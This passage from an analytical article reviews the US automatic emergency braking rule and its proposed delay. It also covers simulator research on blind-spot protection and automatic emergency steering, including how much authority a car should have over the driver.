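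Volkswagen and Toyota wanted the rule to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA calculated that this would add 2,192 minor, 31 moderate and 3 serious injuries and 1 death among pedestrians each year. It valued the loss at $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the rule's benefits for pedestrians. For collisions between cars, NHTSA said its low-speed injury data were too limited for a precise estimate.

The carmakers also argued that the tests were too hard to pass reliably. A car fails if it touches the target in even one run, and the Alliance pointed out that even temperature changes the result. By its figures, the grip of a test track falls from 0.98 at 2 °C to 0.92 at 50 °C, which can lengthen the stopping distance by 2.5 to 3 metres. If a car travelling at 100 km/h braked at the last moment that would avoid a collision on the cold track, it would hit the target on the hot track at about 25 km/h. To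 prevent this, it would have to brake about a tenth of a second earlier, and manufacturers would have to add such a margin for every source of variation.

NHTSA's evidence that the standard is achievable was mixed. In its 2023 research, one car avoided contact in all but three tests. Those three were among the five in which the vehicle ahead braked, and the car hit the target at about 5 km/h or less. That car cost less than the market average, and its makers hadn't designed it for the new rule. NHTSA also cited IIHS tests against a stationary car at 70 km/h, in which the share of models that avoided contact in every run rose from 10% for model year 2023 to 56% for 2024. The Alliance replied that at 72 km/h only two of the models in NHTSA's tests avoided contact, and that at 65 km/h in the dark no car avoided the pedestrian dummy every time.

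The harder disagreement is about false activations. Toyota argued that high test speeds force AEB to activate earlier, and that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may step back on their own after the car has begun to brake. NHTSA called these concerns speculative because nobody had supplied data on how much false braking would increase. NHTSA had no such data either, and its cost-benefit analysis assumed that false activations would remain as frequent as in current cars. It argued that benefits 17 to 21 times the costs left a wide margin for error.

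The braking formula supports the carmakers' premise, since a car travelling at 100 km/h must decide to brake at least 1.5 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle. The formula doesn't predict how many of those decisions will be wrong. NHTSA included two false activation tests in the standard, acknowledged that they were not comprehensive, and left other cases of false braking to recalls.

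AEB sometimes can't wait for the driver to react and has almost no time to warn them. In one test, a pedestrian dummy steps out from behind a parked vehicle. The Alliance calculated that a narrow car had about 0.35 seconds to detect the dummy and begin braking, and only 0.15 seconds with the least favourable positions that the rule allowed. NHTSA confirmed the problem and changed the positions, but kept the no-contact requirement.

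The Alliance then sued in the federal appeals court in Washington on 17 January 2025, three days before a new administration ordered agencies to review pending rules (National Law Review). NHTSA (2025) postponed the effective date of its latest amendments to 20 March 2025, and in February the court suspended the case at the government's request. The compliance deadline did not change. By September 2025, the agency was planning to give manufacturers two more years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*.

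On 24 November 2026, NHTSA formally proposed to move the automatic emergency braking deadline for major manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The extension is still a proposal, although NHTSA's announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public has 60 days to comment after the notice of proposed rulemaking is published, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change.

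NHTSA based the proposal partly on preliminary tests of model-year 2025 cars, which had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no pass rates. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". This is compatible with the improvement IIHS found at 70 km/h, because stopping from 100 km/h takes twice the distance. In the notice, which the truckers' magazine Land Line quotes, NHTSA also gives a commercial reason: manufacturers might be unable to certify some cars and could then not sell them.

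Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, argues that carmakers already had more than five years and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. That figure is little guide to how well those systems work. Under the voluntary promise of 2016, a system qualified if it cut the speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that slowed from 25 to 15 mph (24 km/h) before hitting a stationary vehicle could therefore qualify.

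The Alliance welcomed the proposal but wants changes to the standard itself. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French version of a Reuters report, says that the lawsuit was still pending and that the Alliance's president said cars built to the current standard would brake erratically and confuse their drivers. NHTSA is now asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. Two years ago, it decided that the lack of such data was no reason to relax the rule.

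### How many crashes AEB prevents

The largest American estimate comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool their data with NHTSA. In January 2025 it published a study of about 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023, matched with police crash reports. Cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead about 49% less often than comparable cars without it. The reduction grew from 46% for the oldest models in the study to 52% for the newest.

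An earlier IIHS study, Jessica Cicchino's *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (2017), found 27% fewer front-to-rear crashes in cars that only warned the driver and 50% fewer in cars that also braked. Braking did better than warning alone, as Inagaki and Sheridan's formulas predict, though both reductions are well below the illustrative 66% and 94%.

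Such studies compare cars that people chose to buy, so some of the difference may be due to the drivers. Careful drivers may have been more likely to pay for AEB when it was optional. Police reports also omit many minor collisions. Researchers often lack mileage records, so they compare the number of crashes that AEB should prevent with the number of a type it should not affect, commonly being struck from behind. If sudden automatic braking causes more cars to be struck from behind, this method overstates the benefit.

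NHTSA projects that FMVSS 127 will save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. It compared the average car in its track tests with the best performer, so these figures estimate the added benefit of better AEB over the systems already on the road.

The benefit for pedestrians is smaller and less certain. PARTS found about 9% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. Cicchino's *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022) found a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes, but none in the dark on unlit roads.

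## Blind-spot protection when the driver is making a mistake

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes when the driver has failed to, but blind-spot protection has to counter the driver's steering when the driver starts to change lanes without noticing a car alongside.

Carmakers' first blind-spot systems used a warning light. Sensors near the rear bumper detect a vehicle in the next lane and turn on a lamp in or near the door mirror. If the driver indicates towards that vehicle, the lamp may flash or the car may sound an alert. If the driver begins to move across anyway, some cars also steer gently back or brake the wheels on one side to turn the car towards its own lane. Drivers can usually override these interventions, so they are a form of soft protection.

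*Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions* (Alzamili, 2020) cites accident data showing that when a driver begins a lane change that ends in a crash, the other vehicle is most often in a small area, between 1 metre ahead of the driver's front bumper and 9 metres behind the rear bumper. Part of that area is the blind spot, which the driver can't see through the windscreen or in the mirrors.

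*Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding* (Inagaki, 2008) distinguishes a machine's authority to act when a person can't from its authority to stop a person from doing what they want. Inagaki sees no serious concern about the first but calls the second controversial. The driver in the earlier example, who was looking away when the car ahead braked, had no plan that automatic braking could spoil. A driver who turns the wheel has a reason to leave the lane, and the car's sensors may not detect that reason. If the car wrongly blocks the lane change, it keeps the driver in the lane they were trying to leave.

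### How the car recognises a lane change

The simplest method is to wait until the driver steers. In Alzamili's first experiment, the car intervened when the driver turned the wheel more than 0.033 radians (just under 2 degrees) towards a vehicle in the next lane, if that vehicle was within 5 metres or a collision was less than two seconds away.

A car could detect an intended lane change earlier by watching the driver's eyes. Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* describes a model, based on people driving a large truck in a simulator, that infers this intent from how often the driver checks the side mirror. With no glances, an intention to change lanes is extremely unlikely. One glance indicates low intent, two or three indicate medium intent, and four or more indicate high intent. Drivers began to check the mirror much more often about ten seconds before they changed lanes, and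 professional truck drivers filmed on real roads behaved similarly.

Itoh suggests that the car should offer support only if the driver does not seem to have noticed a truck coming up from behind. But glances are better evidence of what the driver intends than of what the driver has seen. If the truck is in the blind spot, a careful driver can check the mirror four times and still not know it is there.

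### Why drivers accepted braking but not a blocked lane change

In *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, Inagaki and Itoh (2006) tested hard protection on ten students in a moving-base simulator. The students drove at about 80 km/h in the left lane of a Japanese-style motorway, where drivers overtake on the right. Every three seconds a voice gave them two single digits to add, which left them less attention for traffic.

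In one scenario, a display gave about 450 metres' notice that the student's lane was closed. As the student prepared to move right, a faster car entered the blind spot, where the student could see it only by looking carefully over the shoulder. In another scenario, the overtaking lane was closed, and a faster car cut in front of the student and braked sharply behind a slower car.

Each student drove without support, with a spoken warning, and with a car that acted. To prevent the lane change, the car cancelled the student's steering and stayed in its lane. When the other car cut in, it applied the brakes. Each scenario contained two dangerous events, so there were 20 events for each kind of support:

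| Danger | Collisions without support | Collisions with a warning | Collisions when the car acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden car in the next lane | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 (steering cancelled) |
| Car cutting in and braking | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 (automatic braking) |

The students accepted automatic braking as readily as the warning, but rated the cancelled steering as less acceptable than the warning. Inagaki and Itoh concluded that a warning was better for the lane change and automatic action was better for braking. The collision counts alone wouldn't justify preferring a warning for the lane change, because the difference between one collision and three could easily be chance. Some collisions happened even with hard protection, and Inagaki and Itoh don't explain why.

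*Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) offers an explanation for the ratings. In the experiment, drivers accepted action started by the system as long as it could not cause an automation surprise, in which the machine does something its user neither expects nor understands. Drivers who see a car cut in understand at once why the brakes come on, but they have no such explanation when they steer towards an apparently empty lane and the car goes straight on.

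This is plausible, but the two scenarios differ in another way. The automatic brakes did what the driver would have wanted to do, while cancelling the steering worked against the driver. The students may have disliked being opposed, whether or not they understood the reason. Their ratings of the cancelled steering's effectiveness did not differ significantly from those of the warning, so doubts about how well it worked probably don't explain why they rejected it. To separate surprise from opposition, an experimenter would have to block a lane change when the driver can see the other car, or brake for a danger that the driver can't see.

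Later experiments suggest that drivers don't reject a system just because it opposes them. *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) compared three kinds of support for a driver about to move towards a vehicle in the blind spot: an alert, a heavier steering wheel, and hard protection, in which the car cancelled the driver's steering input. Drivers found hard protection as acceptable as the other two, even though it again opposed them completely.

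### Hard protection, soft protection and warnings compared

Hard protection also prevented more collisions than soft protection in Itoh and Inagaki's simulator, as the formulas for the two predict.

Drivers had almost as many collisions with soft protection as with a warning sound, even though soft protection also stiffens the steering wheel.

An earlier experiment suggests why. Itoh reports collisions from a study he carried out with Inagaki and Nagai, in which drivers approached a slower vehicle and had a reason to change lanes. The traffic in the next lane varied:

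| Traffic in the next lane | No support | Warning | Slightly heavier wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car in the blind spot | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| A car that is hard to see | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| A car in the blind spot and another visible in the mirror | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| A car in the blind spot and another visible far behind | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

When the hidden car was the only one, the heavier wheel prevented every collision and the warning failed four times. Both collisions with the heavier wheel happened when the driver could also see a second car. Itoh suggests that the driver thought the wheel was resisting because of the car in the mirror. If that car is far away, the driver may conclude that the system is overcautious, steer against the resistance, and hit the car in the blind spot.

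In *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008) conclude more generally that incorrect reasoning under uncertainty can undo soft protection. The driver notices the stiff wheel but finds a sensible, wrong explanation for it.

Two collisions are weak evidence for this. A warning sound can be misunderstood in the same way, yet drivers who heard one had no collisions when a second car was visible. The remedy is still worth trying because the car only has to indicate which vehicle it has detected. Itoh describes a door mirror that changes its angle to bring the hidden vehicle into view. The mirror helped drivers recognise a vehicle in the blind spot, but he says more work is needed to find out whether it prevents the misunderstanding.

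The strength of the resistance matters too. In Alzamili's first experiment, the friction of the steering wheel rose from 1 to 9.6 newton metres. On a wheel with a radius of 19 cm, that raises the force needed at the rim from about 5 newtons to about 50, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. Drivers can't miss such a change, but most adults can overcome it. Making the wheel much stiffer would turn soft protection into hard protection for weaker drivers, who could no longer override it as strong drivers could.

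### When drivers misunderstand what the system can do

Alzamili, whose papers with Itoh appear under the name Muslim, ran three simulator experiments with a total of 130 drivers. In the first, 24 drivers had the stiffer wheel and 24 had automatic steering that disconnected the steering wheel from the road wheels and kept the car in its lane. Drivers with automatic steering could still brake and accelerate, and they heard one tone just before the car took over the steering, a second when the danger in the next lane had passed, and a third when they could steer again.

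Each driver met two dangers that the systems could handle, both with a car in the blind spot, and two that the systems couldn't detect. In one of the latter two, a car came up from behind at 100 km/h while the driver was travelling at 80 km/h. The driver could see it in the mirror but didn't know that the system couldn't detect it. In the other, the system first intervened because of a motorcycle in the blind spot, and then the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly. Braking alone was almost certain to fail, so the driver had to steer.

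| Danger | Collision with | Stiffer wheel | Automatic steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the system's limits | Vehicle in the next lane | 6 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Within the system's limits | Vehicle ahead | 1 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Outside the system's limits | Vehicle in the next lane | 23 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
| Outside the system's limits | Vehicle ahead | 9 of 48 | 20 of 48 |

Within the limits, automatic steering prevented every collision with the vehicle alongside. With the stiffer wheel, collisions occurred in six of 48 events (12.5%). The simulated system always detected these vehicles, so the six collisions give a rough idea of how often drivers push through a stiff wheel or turn back too late. This rate is close to the 15% assumed in the illustration of the formulas.

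Both systems did badly outside their limits. Muslim and Itoh, in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, attribute this to drivers overestimating what the systems could do. The drivers assumed that the systems were completely reliable, so they may have taken a wheel that turned freely as a sign that the lane was clear. If so, their trust made the effects of a missed detection worse. But a car approaching at high speed is easy to misjudge, and some of these drivers would probably have crashed without any system. The experiment had no group without support for comparison.

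The clearest difference is in the last row. Drivers whose steering the car had taken over ran into the vehicle ahead more than twice as often as drivers with a stiff wheel, and they were slower to brake after the first tone. Alzamili suggests that the automatic action distracted them, since turning the wheel no longer changed the car's direction. When the danger was outside the system's limits, they also turned the wheel further than the other group.

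The delay in returning control may have made this worse. Drivers got their steering back three seconds after a tone signalled that the danger in the next lane was over. At 80 km/h, the car travels 67 metres in that time. The delay makes the return less abrupt in normal traffic, but it is dangerous when the driver suddenly needs to steer.

Acceptance followed the same pattern as safety. Drivers accepted automatic steering more than the stiffer wheel when the danger was within the system's limits, and less when it was outside them. The first result supports Inagaki and colleagues' explanation, because the automatic steering opposed the driver completely but a tone announced it. The drivers had also experienced two such events in practice drives, so they knew what to expect. In 2006, Inagaki and Itoh had suggested making such an intervention acceptable to drivers through designs that avoid surprise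 or through soft protection.

### Blocking only where the driver can't see

In the second experiment, Alzamili gave the systems a wider range so they could also detect fast cars from behind, and added a compromise, an adaptive system whose authority depended on the other vehicle's position. If the driver could see that vehicle through the front window, the wheel became moderately stiff, at 5 newton metres. The resistance rose to 7 newton metres if the vehicle was visible in the mirror and 9.6 if it was a fast car from behind. The system took over the steering only when the vehicle was in the blind spot.

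The adaptive system gives the car the most authority when the driver's ability is lowest. Forty drivers, in four groups of ten, each faced four dangerous lane changes, for 40 events per group. There were 27 collisions without support, ten with the stiffer wheel, five with the adaptive system and none with automatic steering throughout.

When the other vehicle was in the blind spot, collisions rose only for drivers without support and those with the stiffer wheel. Most of the adaptive system's five collisions therefore probably happened where it only stiffened the wheel. This fits the average time drivers needed to get back into their lane, which was 3.15 seconds without support, 2.55 with the stiffer wheel, 2.07 with the adaptive system and 1.16 with automatic steering.

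Drivers nevertheless trusted the adaptive system more than the one that always took over. This doesn't fit well with the theory that drivers mainly object to surprise, because the adaptive system blocked them exactly where they could not see the reason. Perhaps people mind being overruled less when they know they can't see. The groups were small, though, and Alzamili warns that drivers who met several dangers in one day may have learned to expect them.

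The third experiment tested the effect of training. Forty-two drivers came once a week for four weeks and drove through the same four kinds of danger each time. In the first week, without support, they had 77 collisions in 168 events. In the second week, after reading a manual and with the adaptive system switched on, they had 26. With practical training in how to respond to the system, they had eight in the third week and none in the fourth.

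Muslim and Itoh credit the training for the improvement after the second week. Some of it must be due to repetition, but no comparison group faced the same dangers without training, so the study can't show how much. The drop from 77 to 26 also combines the effects of the system and of a second visit to the simulator. Even if training accounts for all of the later improvement, few new-car buyers will spend two hours practising dangerous lane changes, so a design that depends on such training would lose much of its benefit on the road.

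### The tanker ahead

*機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can machines prevent accidents caused by human error?"; Inagaki [稲垣], 2018) gives a counterexample to hard protection that doesn't depend on a driver's misunderstanding. A driver is following a tanker full of petrol too closely to stop when it suddenly brakes. The driver swerves right without time to think about what might be coming up in that lane. A vehicle is approaching there, so hard protection keeps the car straight. The astonished driver turns the wheel further, but the car hits the tanker. With soft protection, the driver could have forced the car into the other lane.

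Automatic emergency braking (AEB) would prevent many of these collisions. If the vehicle ahead brakes normally, a car that begins to brake within half a second can usually stop in time, so the driver doesn't need to move into the other lane.

Now suppose the car is travelling at 80 km/h, 25 metres behind the tanker, and the tanker hits something and stops within 10 metres, so the car has 35 metres before it reaches the tanker. If AEB brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second, the car still hits the tanker at 38 km/h. An alert driver who begins to swerve after 0.7 seconds and needs another 0.76 seconds to move 2 metres sideways covers about 32 metres and just gets past. In this case, hard protection blocks the only manoeuvre that avoids the crash. The counterexample therefore works only if the obstacle stops abnormally fast, the driver follows very closely, or AEB reacts late.

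The other vehicle's position also matters. If it is directly alongside, a driver who changes lanes avoids the tanker but hits another car, whose occupants share the harm. If it is still some way behind, its driver may be able to brake, and hard protection keeps the first driver from using the gap. Inagaki's example is more convincing in the second case.

Inagaki's main argument is that the machine cannot correctly determine whether the driver is making an error. The driver may not have noticed the approaching vehicle, may have noticed it and judged that it was far enough away, or may know about it and consider the swerve the only way to avoid something worse. In all three cases, the driver turns the wheel in the same direction. Inagaki therefore regards soft protection as the safer choice, although he accepts that an accident will happen if the driver was mistaken.

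Designers could answer part of this argument without making the car infer the driver's intentions. A car with AEB already monitors the road ahead. If it calculates that braking can't prevent a collision, it could stop blocking the steering, or only make the wheel stiffer. Alzamili's automatic steering could not do this because it could not detect that the vehicle ahead had stopped. However, the car would have to make the right calculation within a few tenths of a second, and the designer would still have to decide what it should do when both lanes are dangerous.

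Alzamili's sudden-stop scenario is close to a test of the tanker example, and it allows a rough estimate of how common such cases would have to be for automatic steering to cause more collisions than it prevents. Within the system's limits, drivers had seven collisions in 48 events with the stiffer wheel and three with automatic steering, so automatic steering prevented about 8 collisions per 100 events. Outside the limits, they had 32 collisions with the stiffer wheel and 40 with automatic steering. Neither system could detect the fast car approaching from behind, so the eight extra collisions with automatic steering probably came from the 24 sudden stops, which would be 33 more collisions per 100 sudden stops.

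If p is the share of dangerous lane changes that involve a sudden stop, the two systems would cause equally many collisions when:

33p = 8(1 − p)

The break-even share of sudden stops is about one in five. Such stops are presumably much rarer on real roads, which favours hard protection. But the counts are small, and the calculation treats all collisions as equally harmful, although running into a stopped tanker is likely to be far worse than scraping a car alongside. If hitting the tanker does ten times as much harm, a much smaller share of sudden stops would favour the stiff wheel.

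The estimate also leaves out what drivers will accept. Inagaki noted in 2011 that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection to hard protection, and some may switch off a system that blocks them.

### Blind-spot intervention in the US rating programme

American buyers will soon be able to see which cars pass a test of blind-spot intervention. In late 2024, NHTSA added blind-spot warning and blind-spot intervention to its New Car Assessment Program, along with lane keeping assistance and automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. The program awards cars up to five stars for crash protection. Participation is voluntary, but nearly all the major carmakers take part.

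The additions were due to apply from model year 2026. According to *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, NHTSA postponed the start to model year 2027 in a notice of 22 September 2025. The agency wanted time to finish validation tests on model year 2025 cars and to explain the new results clearly on its website. Model year 2026 cars that met the criteria could still receive credit, and would keep it for 2027 unless hardware or software changes affected their test performance.

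A car that passes NHTSA's blind-spot intervention test gets a checkmark on the agency's website, but its star rating doesn't change. The checkmark gives carmakers a reason to fit the feature, but because the result is only pass or fail, buyers can't learn from it how hard the car resists the driver or whether the driver can override it.

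## Emergency steering with the driver's hands on the wheel

The driver's hands get in the way when a car steers by itself, because in most cars a mechanical column joins the steering wheel to the front wheels. The driver's feet seldom interfere with automatic braking. On fast roads, a car can still swerve around a stationary obstacle when it is too late to avoid it by braking. An automatic swerve could therefore prevent crashes that automatic emergency braking (AEB) can't, provided the driver's arms don't keep the steering wheel from turning.

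### Why drivers resist the swerve

When the steering wheel suddenly turns, it pulls on the driver's arms, and the stretched muscles tighten by reflex before the driver has decided anything. A startled driver may also grip harder or deliberately steer back.

A simple model treats the motor as a spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle the computer has chosen. The driver's arms are a second spring that holds the wheel straight, and the tyres also pull it back towards the centre. The wheel settles where these forces balance:

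actual angle / chosen angle = k(motor) / (k(motor) + k(arms) + k(tyres))

Each k is a stiffness, in newton metres per radian. Engineers use the broader term impedance, which also covers resistance to speed and acceleration. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020), a simulator study of emergency swerves, used a stiffness of 5.96 or 18.46 for the motor and 1.98 for the tyres. If the driver's arms add 10 (an illustrative figure), the weaker motor achieves 33% of the chosen angle and the stronger one 61%. With the driver's hands off the wheel, they achieve 75% and 90%. The computer can choose a larger angle when the car turns too little, but that takes time, and the computer may have only a second.

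Hesse, Schieben and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested automatic emergency steering on 40 drivers in a simulator (*Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*). While each driver was travelling at 100 km/h, a vehicle appeared in front of the car, too late to avoid by braking. For 30 of the drivers, the car steered left 1.4 seconds before it would have hit the vehicle, with a torque of up to 9.9 newton metres. All ten drivers without this help crashed, as did 18 of the 30 with it. The car had to move 1.85 metres sideways to avoid a collision, but on average it moved only 1.5 to 1.8 metres because some drivers steered back or held the wheel tightly.

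The 30 drivers later experienced a false activation with oncoming traffic in the other lane. Six of the ten who felt two short tugs on the wheel just before the swerve kept the car in its lane, compared with three of the ten who had no warning and one of the ten who heard a beep. A tug to the left indicates that the car is about to go left, which may have helped drivers steer against the swerve.

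### Disconnecting the steering wheel

In a car with steer-by-wire, sensors measure the angle of the steering wheel and motors turn the front wheels, so a computer can ignore the driver's steering for a moment. Hesse and colleagues tried this on a test track with 45 drivers in a converted Volkswagen Passat. When an obstacle moved into the lane at 50 km/h, the car swerved and disconnected the steering wheel for half a second. During the next 0.3 seconds, drivers could reconnect it by steering against the swerve, and after that it reconnected in any case. For comparison, another group had a wheel that stayed connected while a motor applied torque to it:

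| Situation | Connected wheel | Disconnected wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the lane, 50 km/h: driver avoided it | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| False activation, 30 km/h: driver kept the car in its lane | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The connected wheel had almost the same effect as no automatic steering, although the results look like a perfect trade-off. The car moved 0.45 metres sideways with the connected wheel and 0.36 metres when drivers had no help. A stronger motor would probably have avoided some of the obstacles, as one did in the simulator, but drivers would have found its false activations harder to correct.

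Even at 30 km/h, disconnecting the driver from the steering for half a second was enough for a false activation to take the car out of its lane. A later simulator study by the same team used an improved method of reconnecting the driver, but Hesse and colleagues still regard control over false activations as a problem.

Drivers also keep turning the steering wheel when it is disconnected from the front wheels. In *Road-Departure Prevention in an Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Situation*, Katzourakis, de Winter and colleagues (2014) asked 30 people in a simulator to drive at 50 km/h around an area marked by pylons without leaving the road. When the computer corrected the front wheels directly, the car stayed on the road, but drivers made unintended steering movements and hit pylons. The system detected the edge of the road but not the pylons, so it could steer towards the pylons to keep the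 car on the road.

In the same experiment, a gentle torque on the wheel had no significant effect on the car's path. The torque was limited to 0.5 newton metres per radian, a twelfth of the weaker setting used by Bhardwaj and colleagues, so stronger guidance might still have an effect.

### How stiffly the machine should hold the wheel

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared disconnection with both a strong and a weak motor. Their 48 participants, aged 20 to 30, drove at a constant 60 km/h and could not brake. Pedestrians, deer and vehicles came from the right and stopped in the lane, and the automation began to steer left when the obstacle was 17 metres, or about one second, away.

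For one group of 16 drivers, the computer ignored the driver's steering during the swerve, although the driver could feel the wheel turn. In the other two groups, the wheel stayed connected. A driver who held the wheel one radian (57 degrees) away from the computer's chosen angle had to resist about 97 newtons with high impedance and about 31 newtons with low impedance, measured at the rim, 19 cm from the wheel's center.

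Each driver met eight obstacles that the automation handled correctly, for a total of 128 per group. In the last drive, the automation failed to respond to an obstacle for half of the drivers (a missed detection). For the other half, it steered into oncoming traffic when their own lane was clear (a false activation).

| What the automation did | Collisions, disconnected | Collisions, high impedance | Collisions, low impedance |
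|---|---|---|---|
| Worked correctly | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Missed detection | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| False activation | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Drivers who could easily overpower the automation hit almost a quarter of the obstacles when it worked, but being able to overpower it saved five out of eight drivers when it steered into oncoming traffic. The differences when the automation failed to detect an obstacle could be due to chance.

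High impedance protected drivers from false activations barely better than disconnecting the wheel did. Drivers in the high-impedance group reported that they had recognised the fault but couldn't overpower the motor in time. A designer therefore can't show that drivers remain in control merely by leaving the wheel connected, because these drivers had the authority to override the machine without being able to do so.

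High impedance also led to wider swerves. The cars' maximum distance from the centre of their lane averaged 4.12 metres, compared with 3.70 metres when the wheel was disconnected, and a few cars went beyond the edge of the road. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that drivers resisted the motor at first and then gave way when they saw the obstacle, which would have removed their resistance while the motor was still pulling hard.

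They had also expected drivers with a disconnected wheel to be slower to take back control afterwards, but found no significant difference. This is reassuring for cases where the swerve has succeeded, the car is back in its lane, and the driver only has to press a button.

The experimenters had told participants that the automation would always help them, and it had then done so eight times in a row. Drivers who had been warned of faults might have reacted faster. The false activations were also about as dangerous as they could be, because they happened when a car was oncoming, which isn't always the case on a real road.

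Sharing control worked better when drivers had more time. In Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues' *Who's the Boss?* (2020), 11 people drove at 36 km/h and could see obstacles from 40 metres away, which gave them about four seconds to respond. Two of every ten obstacles were invisible to the driver and another two to the automation. Drivers either switched control with a button, had a machine that took over when it predicted a collision, or shared the steering through forces on the wheel. Sharing gave the best overall results. These drivers knew that the automation would miss some obstacles, and four seconds is long enough to feel what the motor is doing and respond, while one second probably isn't.

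Bhardwaj and colleagues propose automation that holds the wheel firmly when its confidence is high and yields to the driver when its confidence is low. This would help if confidence fell before a false activation, but it may also be high when the automation has mistaken a shadow for a pedestrian.

Other designers adapt the machine's authority to the driver. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) describes a system that measures muscle activity in the driver's forearms. Eighteen people made double lane changes in a simulator. With adaptive authority, they had a lower workload and lower risk of leaving their lane than with fixed authority or no help, whether or not they were distracted. Distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the wheel when the machine's authority was fixed. The experiment suggests that adapting to the driver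 helps during planned manoeuvres, but it didn't test a surprise swerve or a false activation.

### Should driver and car share control or trade it?

These experiments are part of a wider disagreement. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) wrote up a debate they had held in front of students for ten years. Abbink defends haptic shared control, in which driver and automation both apply force to a connected steering wheel or pedal. De Winter defends traded control, and Petermeijer looks for common ground.

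Abbink begins with the problems people can have when they supervise a machine. They can lose track of the road or of what the automation is doing, get out of practice, and have too little to do for long periods and then too much. They may also take more risks, rely on the machine where they shouldn't, or switch it off in annoyance. He argues that drivers who constantly feel the machine's forces stay involved and learn its limits. In one simulator experiment, a sensor failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers who shared the steering with the automation stayed on the road, while those who had handed it over reacted too late and left the road.

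Abbink would have the driver and the car trade control once carmakers accept responsibility for what the automation does. As long as the law expects drivers to correct the automation's failures, he thinks the car should keep them involved in steering.

De Winter replies that sharing control keeps human error in the system and has little benefit. In one study, drivers with haptic guidance stayed on average 7.4 cm from the centre of the lane, compared with 8.7 cm without it, but they also drove faster, at 113 km/h instead of 106. If the driver tries to change lanes while the system is steering to stay in the lane, they push against each other. The forces can also be too weak to feel, so the driver may not know whether the system is on.

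De Winter uses the collision counts from the 2020 impedance study to estimate how often emergencies would end in a collision. If the automation works in 99% of emergencies and steers into traffic in 1%, he expects 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies with a disconnected wheel, 55 with high impedance and 228 with low impedance. Even if the automation failed in a quarter of emergencies, disconnection would still lead to slightly fewer collisions.

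This calculation leaves out how rare emergencies are. In the experiment, the false activation happened when there was no obstacle in the driver's lane, so on a real road such faults would occur during ordinary driving, of which there is far more. It makes more sense to count them per real emergency. If r is the number of false activations that meet an oncoming car for each real emergency, the expected collisions per emergency are:

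Disconnected wheel: r

Low impedance: 0.227 + 0.375r

Disconnecting the wheel therefore causes fewer collisions only if r is below about 0.36, or roughly one such false activation for every three emergencies. If one false swerve in ten met an oncoming car, designers could allow between three and four false swerves per emergency. Warning systems give far more false alarms than that, so automatic steering would need much stronger evidence of danger than they do. The threshold is rough because the 0.375 comes from only eight drivers, but De Winter's conclusion still depends on a rate of false activation that the experiment didn't measure.

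Abbink excludes emergency braking and steering from his argument because they do what no human could do in time, and because they intervene so late that nobody relies on them. De Winter calls this a fallacy that protects Abbink's claim by removing the counterexample. That criticism seems unfair, since the definition of shared control in their joint introduction already limits it to tasks that either partner could perform alone. With one second left, a driver who is looking away could not swerve unaided, but one who has seen the obstacle could, and the car may be unable to detect whether the driver has seen it.

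Petermeijer thinks the other two disagree mainly because they have different driving conditions in mind. Traded control works where the surroundings are simple, the automation is reliable and drivers get plenty of notice before they have to take over. Shared control is better where the limits of the automation are unclear and the driver may have to correct it quickly. He also notes that both designs annoy drivers when the automation is imperfect. On a test track, he and his colleagues tried both designs with the same algorithm, which steered a car close past a parked one. Under traded control, drivers switched the automation off by taking over, while under shared control they had to push against the wheel. The drivers preferred shared control.

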